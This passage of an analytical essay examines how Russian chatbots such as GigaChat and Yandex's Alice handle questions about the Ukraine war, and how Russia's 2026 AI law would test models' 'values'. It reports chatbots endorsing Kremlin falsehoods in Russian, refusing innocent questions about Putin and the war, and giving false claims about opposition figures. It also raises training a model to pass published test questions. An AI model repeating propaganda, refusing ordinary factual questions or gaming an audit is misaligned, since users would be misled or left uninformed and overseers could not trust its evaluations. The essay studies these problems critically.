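Models trained on foreign text can also repeat Russian narratives. *What does AI think about Ukraine?*, a study by the Ukrainian data journalists of Texty.org.ua and their partner OpenBabylon, tested 27 downloadable models, none of them Russian, on 2,803 multiple-choice questions in English. The most pro-Russian model chose the option classed as Russian propaganda almost a third of the time. On 28 questions, at least 25 of the models chose that option. The study defines propaganda broadly and includes false neutrality, which raises these numbers. Still, a few pro-Russian answers from GigaChat aren't enough to show its Russian developer's influence, since models made in America,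 France and China give such answers too.

### Alice's answers in Russian

Yandex's assistant frames its answers in line with the Russian state much more strongly than GigaChat does. Samokhodskyi (2026), in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, describes a test published in January 2026 by Policy Genome, a project he founded. He asked each of six chatbots seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The questions were about Russian claims, including who provoked the war and whether Ukraine staged the killings in Bucha or had secret bioweapons laboratories.

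In Russian, Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six out of seven answers (86%) and refused none. In English, it refused six out of seven. *Russia's war in Ukraine*, by Euronews journalist Nilsson-Julien, reports that most of its replies in Ukrainian were either refusals or pro-Kremlin answers. *I tested Russia's AI*, by Samokhodskyi, gives examples of the Russian answers: Ukraine started the war with Western backing, the Bucha massacre was staged, and Kyiv has a Nazi government.

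Samokhodskyi's test covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Alice, but not GigaChat. The 86% therefore applies only to Yandex's product and can't be generalized to a "Russian AI" that includes Sber's, particularly as the small test of GigaChat 3 found that only three of 21 answers to similar questions were biased. However, that test used the bare model weights, while Samokhodskyi used a finished product. It is unknown how GigaChat's public service would answer his seven questions.

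DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but in Russian it used Kremlin terms in two of its seven answers (29%), calling the invasion a "special military operation" for "denazification". A model that no Russian company built can evidently pick up the official wording from Russian-language text. Alice's figure was six out of seven, so Yandex's own choices probably played a part too, though seven questions are too few to estimate how large a part.

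Samokhodskyi goes further and writes that Alice has been trained to lie. His evidence for intent is a recording in which Alice replaces a correct answer about Bucha with a refusal. But he told Euronews that he asked the question in English, so the recording shows a check on English answers and doesn't explain why the Russian ones were false. *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, his description of the method, states that the audit isn't meant to prove intent or establish causes.

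Alice behaved differently again six months later. Russia Matters, a website on US–Russian relations, put nine questions in English to five chatbots on 21 July for *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026). Alice declined to say who started the war or who was responsible for starting or continuing it. But its first refusal was in Russian, and when the testers told it to reply in English, it answered "Russia". It also called the conflict a war, and wrote that the official name "special military operation" doesn't change this. The test again didn't include GigaChat.

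In August 2026 Alice, which had asserted Kremlin propaganda about the war in January, gave users advice comparable to GigaChat's media recommendations. Journalists at the independent outlet Verstka noticed that the assistant, by then part of the state-backed messenger Max, was advising people to install Telegram, Signal or WhatsApp instead. According to Meduza's *Even the AI assistant inside Russia's state-backed Max messenger* (2026), it warned that Max lacks end-to-end encryption and may pass data to government agencies on a lawful request, and suggested keeping the app on a separate phone.

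## What the Russian state asks of chatbots, and whose values a national model carries

The pro-war bloggers complained in August 2025 about what GigaChat had recommended. Fifteen months earlier, prominent officials had attacked other Russian chatbots for not answering. Developers can therefore get into trouble for refusals too, which matters for GigaChat because its filter causes so many of them.

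### Officials who wanted an answer

In May 2024 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, described his attempts to question Yandex's chatbot. According to The Bell's *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot*, it wouldn't tell him when the United States passed its law on seizing Russian assets or where to find a monument to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom Moscow reviles. It gave the distance from Kyiv to the Russian city of Belgorod as 429 km, then dodged the question when he asked again.

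None of these questions calls for criticism of Russia, and the first two concern grievances that Russian officials like to raise. Yandex's safeguards seem to have reacted to the topic, regardless of which side the answer would have helped. Medvedev wrote that the evasions gave grounds for regarding the company's managers as foreign agents.

Valery Fadeyev, the head of the Presidential Human Rights Council, similarly complained at a forum that month that Alice and the social media company VK's assistant, Marusia, had refused to discuss the killings in Bucha or the legal status of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. He had expected harsh Western propaganda from ChatGPT, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions*. Instead, it gave one side's opinion and then the other's, which he thought was vague but at least an answer.

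Igor Ashmanov, who sits on the same council, objected to that kind of answer. He saw no sense in telling a child that one source blames the Russians for Bucha while another calls it an American and Ukrainian fake. "The child should have one answer," he said, and he took a similar view of teaching history to teenagers.

Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's head of AI development, defended the refusals as the best thing the company could do for now. He said bad answers would most likely have led to a ban. His caution is understandable, since an answer with both accounts of Bucha might have satisfied Fadeyev but not Ashmanov, and prosecutors treat statements like one of those accounts as "false information" about the army. Silence was risky too after Medvedev's threat on Telegram, but that threat was less serious than criminal prosecution.

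Yandex later moved closer to what Ashmanov wanted. In the test Samokhodskyi published in January 2026, Alice mostly endorsed Kremlin claims in Russian instead of refusing to answer. Official pressure or a new model could explain the change, but nobody outside Yandex has shown which it was.

These complaints concerned Yandex and VK, not Sber. Sber doesn't appear to have given a public defence of GigaChat's refusals comparable to Kraynov's. His reasoning would also apply to Sber, which works under the same laws, but he was speaking for a competitor. Neither GigaChat's refusal message nor its developers' ethical statement identifies who chooses the restricted topics.

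### The AI law of July 2026

Kraynov had to guess from speech laws written for people what the state would tolerate. Law No. 243-FZ, which Putin signed on 26 July 2026, deals with the models themselves. Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) reports that the lower house completed the law's three readings in two days.

The law covers "large foundation models", which Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) describes as programs with at least a billion parameters that can do many tasks and serve as a basis for other software. The main GigaChat 4 model has about 700 billion parameters.

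Developers can apply for one of two statuses, national or sovereign. For either, the Russian state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen without foreign citizenship must control more than half of the company's votes. The model must run in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia. It must also comply with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", and the government decides how to confirm compliance.

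The table shows where the two statuses differ. The computing thresholds come from draft rules that the Ministry of Digital Development put out for comment in November 2026, according to *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*, parliament's newspaper. An exaflop is a quintillion operations a second.

| | National model | Sovereign model |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A Russian company sets the model's essential characteristics and can change them | A Russian company carries out every stage and can reproduce the whole process, including training |
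| Foreign components | Allowed under an open-source licence | Not allowed |
| Computing cluster used in training (draft) | At least 1 exaflop | At least 4 exaflops |

GigaChat looks like a candidate for the higher status. In June an unnamed industry source told the news outlet RBC that Sberbank's model met the sovereign criteria and Yandex's met the national ones, according to Meduza. But the source spoke before parliament passed the law and the ministry published its computing thresholds. The provisions on both statuses take effect on 1 March 2027, so GigaChat can't have either yet.

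Sber's dependence on foreign hardware may not count against it. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that the bank said in May 2026 that it was looking for Chinese chips to run GigaChat. The think tank sees a paradox in promising technological independence while relying on foreign inputs. The criteria that Pepeliaev Group lists cover who develops the model and who owns the data centre, but not who made the processors. They also set no limit on foreign training text, which Sber has used heavily for at least one model.

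Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the law as mainly an incentive to developers. Violations can lead to liability, but the authorities had set no specific penalties by August, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). A developer that wants neither status can skip the values test, and one that passes gains access to state support, including public procurement, as Business FM reported, citing Vedomosti.

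The reward could become hard to turn down. According to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), the government may reserve sensitive areas, such as its own information systems, for national and sovereign models. If it does, models already in use there on 1 March 2027 can stay until 1 September 2032, provided that the data remains in Russia. A small company with private customers could skip the voluntary test, but Sber, a state-controlled bank whose chatbot will process questions for Putin's phone-in, probably has to take it.

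### How the state would grade a model's values

The ministry's draft rules would have models tested against the phrase about values. A laboratory at the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would give each model a standard set of tasks and compare its answers with reference data. The laboratory could use other neural networks to grade the answers, according to the independent channel TV Rain, which found the draft on a government website. The federal budget would pay for the work.

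A government subcommittee would approve the tasks and the reference data. The laboratory would have up to 15 working days for its examination. The ministry would also send the developer's documents to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and to the agency for technical and export control, which would have 25 working days to reply. A government commission would decide on the status, following the ministry's conclusion.

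The values come from a presidential decree that lists patriotism, strong families, mercy and historical memory, among others. Because these values don't determine what a chatbot should say about Bucha or Navalny, the people who write the reference answers would have to decide, and the political content of the test depends far more on them than on the decree.

The subcommittee would update the set at most once a year, and the public could read it. *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* explains that this lets developers prepare their models in advance. Anton Nemkin, a senior member of the Duma's digital committee, told the newspaper that precise rules leave less room for arbitrary interpretation. That is an advantage over the vague speech laws. But a developer could train a model to pass the published questions without changing much else, and the laboratory might not notice. If the reference answers are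 published too, researchers could compare any chatbot's answers with the ones the state officially wants.

If the laboratory counts a refusal as a pass, Sber could meet the standard by blocking more topics. If it counts a refusal as a failure, Sber would need to replace its preset messages with approved answers, and GigaChat would come to resemble Alice.

The access rules would also require developers to open the model's API to the testers without limiting the content or number of requests. Read literally, this could mean switching off a filter that blocks questions by topic. The laboratory would then grade the model without the filter that produced nearly all of GigaChat's refusals in the Ghent study, while ordinary users would still use the model with it.

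### Ideology, data and Rosneft's objection

Some officials want AI to do more than comply with a list. On 2 December 2026 the Kremlin official Boris Rapoport told a congress of political consultants that the state should build the ideology it wants to promote into AI, Vedomosti reported. He wanted this done quickly, according to Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026), and said that more than half of Russians who use AI rely on foreign models.

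Rapoport's speech isn't a rule, and it doesn't show that Sber has built any ideology into GigaChat. His urgency suggests he thinks the work is still to be done. His figure also points to a practical limit, because a domestic chatbot can't spread an ideology to people who use foreign chatbots instead.

The Russian state oil company Rosneft commented on the draft law that building domestic models in isolation was technically impossible, since Russia lacks both the infrastructure and enough relevant data in Russian. *CPD*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, reports this from an account by Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation. The centre is a government body of a country at war with Russia, and it calls Rosneft's comment sabotage. That description goes too far, because other large companies and business associations also criticised the first version of the bill, and parliament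 accepted some of their objections, though it kept the clause on values.

The centre also cites, to support Rosneft's point about data, complaints that GigaChat refers to banned websites. These complaints suggest a somewhat different problem. Meduza and The Bell publish a great deal in Russian, and the state doesn't want a model to learn from it. Leaving that text out would make the shortage worse.

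In November Putin urged government bodies and institutions of science, art and culture to digitise more of their material for training domestic models, the business daily Kommersant reported. The new law also gives developers access to state data, according to Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026). Archives and museum catalogues could well improve a model's Russian and its knowledge of Russian culture, but they would do less to change how it describes the war that began in Ukraine in 2022.

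### Anna Ryzhova on control at home

Anna Ryzhova, a researcher at the University of Passau in Germany, studies how language models are adapted to Russian propaganda. Her article *Two Faces of Russia's AI Strategy* appeared in the *Russian Analytical Digest* in October 2026, and she discussed it on Meduza's podcast in December. She argues that Moscow acts abroad as a "norm entrepreneur", a state that tries to set standards for others, and promotes its code of AI ethics at BRICS and other international forums. At home, it favours Russian chatbots and makes Western ones harder to reach without banning them, and civil society has no say in these policies.

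Meduza reports her finding that GigaChat and Alice both refuse to answer even innocent questions about Putin. One question discussed in the episode is whether he is a good leader. A cautious chatbot from any country might decline to give its own opinion on that, but it could still set out what supporters and critics say, as ChatGPT did with the subjects that interested Fadeyev.

This evidence is more recent than Meduza's ten questions or the Ghent study, but it doesn't include a count or a named version. It also fits the officials' complaints of 2024. A chatbot built to promote the Kremlin would say that Putin is a good leader, not refuse to answer. Ryzhova's example therefore suggests that the developers are more afraid of any statement about the president than eager to praise him.

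### Whether Russia needs a model with its own values

Putin made the official case for domestic models on 26 November 2026, the day GigaChat 4 came out, at a conference organised by Sber, according to a RIA Novosti photo caption. He argued that a model trained on foreign values conveys those values to millions of people without their noticing and so shapes how they think. He said Russia must therefore control the behaviour of its own models, and spoke of the sovereignty of "our thinking".

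The premise that models carry values is sound, because developers choose the training text and decide which answers to reward. The resulting answers can favour one side. GPT-4o-mini's, for example, leaned towards the American view of disputes with the Soviet Union.

In *Об идеологических предвзятостях генеративного ИИ*, published in a Russian public relations journal, Baysha and Trofimov (2026) examine a report that ChatGPT wrote on the conflict in Ukraine since the Maidan protests of 2013–2014. They used discourse analysis, which looks at how a text defines a problem and assigns roles to the people in it, and found a black-and-white story that left out important nuances. They conclude that ChatGPT reproduced a negative image of Russia that was already normal in Western politics.

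A close reading of one report can show how that report is slanted, but not how often ChatGPT writes this way or whether Western training text is the cause. To test the cause, the researchers would need to repeat the prompts and compare models with different training. One-sidedness is also not always bias, because on some questions about the war, such as whether Russian troops killed civilians in Bucha, the evidence is one-sided and a balanced answer would mislead.

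*The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025), a larger study, found that Western chatbots failed Russian speakers in a way the Russian government would be unlikely to object to. It tested ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) in Russian, Ukrainian and English, and compared their answers about Putin's government with those about the Russian opposition and about American and Ukrainian politicians.

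Bard consistently refused questions about Putin in Russian, even when Google's search engine had the information. Its refusals generally followed censorship guidelines that, according to leaked Yandex data, came from the Russian authorities. It was also more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about opponents of the Russian government, such as Alexei Navalny and Volodymyr Zelensky. GPT-4 and GPT-4o made fewer mistakes, though they made more in Russian and Ukrainian than in English.

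This supports the general claim that a foreign company's choices can serve Russian users badly. It doesn't support Putin's version, in which foreign models spread hostile values, because Bard's refusals to answer protected him. The study covers older products too, and in the Ghent data from late 2024, Gemini refused far fewer requests in Russian than GigaChat did.

A model developed in Russia won't necessarily have Russian values. GigaChat-Max chose the American view over the Soviet one in both English and Russian. According to *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*, Putin said that one model can pass its preferences through data to another with a similar architecture. If so, a national model built from foreign open-source parts, which the law he signed allows, might bring in the influence he warned about.

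OpenAI decides how ChatGPT should talk about politics, and users who dislike the result can switch to Claude, Grok or DeepSeek. In Russia, the state can enforce its values through speech laws that apply to all Russian developers, and those seeking either status will face the same reference answers.

Russia's government can't easily show that the values it would enforce are those of Russians at large. A defender of its approach could reply that a government at least represents a country, whereas private companies have no mandate to decide what millions of people read. But a government's mandate depends on people being free to argue with it, and Russia punishes true statements about the war. Having legal rules for models doesn't by itself set Russia apart. Noels and colleagues, who also ask who defines harm and with what legitimacy, note that law shapes models elsewhere: Chinese rules require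 generative AI to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", and the EU makes developers of powerful models assess systemic risks.

Refusals also weaken the case for a national model. If Russians need a chatbot that explains events from a Russian point of view, a message that the topic is restricted doesn't meet that need. Fadeyev made essentially this complaint in 2024. He wanted a Russian answer on Donetsk and Bucha, but it was ChatGPT that gave him each side's view.

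The Ghent researchers make a better argument for models from many countries, which is that every developer leaves something out. They call for ideological and geographic diversity among public models, and for more openness about moderation, so that users can make informed choices. GigaChat's open weights contribute to that diversity by letting people abroad study and adapt a large model from outside the United States and China. The public service contributes less, because it filters an undisclosed list of topics, which adds no new view and doesn't let users see what they are missing.

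For people in Russia, the gain depends on whether GigaChat is used alongside foreign models or replaces them. If Rapoport's count is right, most Russians who use AI still turn to foreign models, so they can compare answers from models made in different countries. Making foreign models harder to reach, and perhaps barring them from government systems, would leave Russians with fewer points of view even if Sber and Yandex released new models often.
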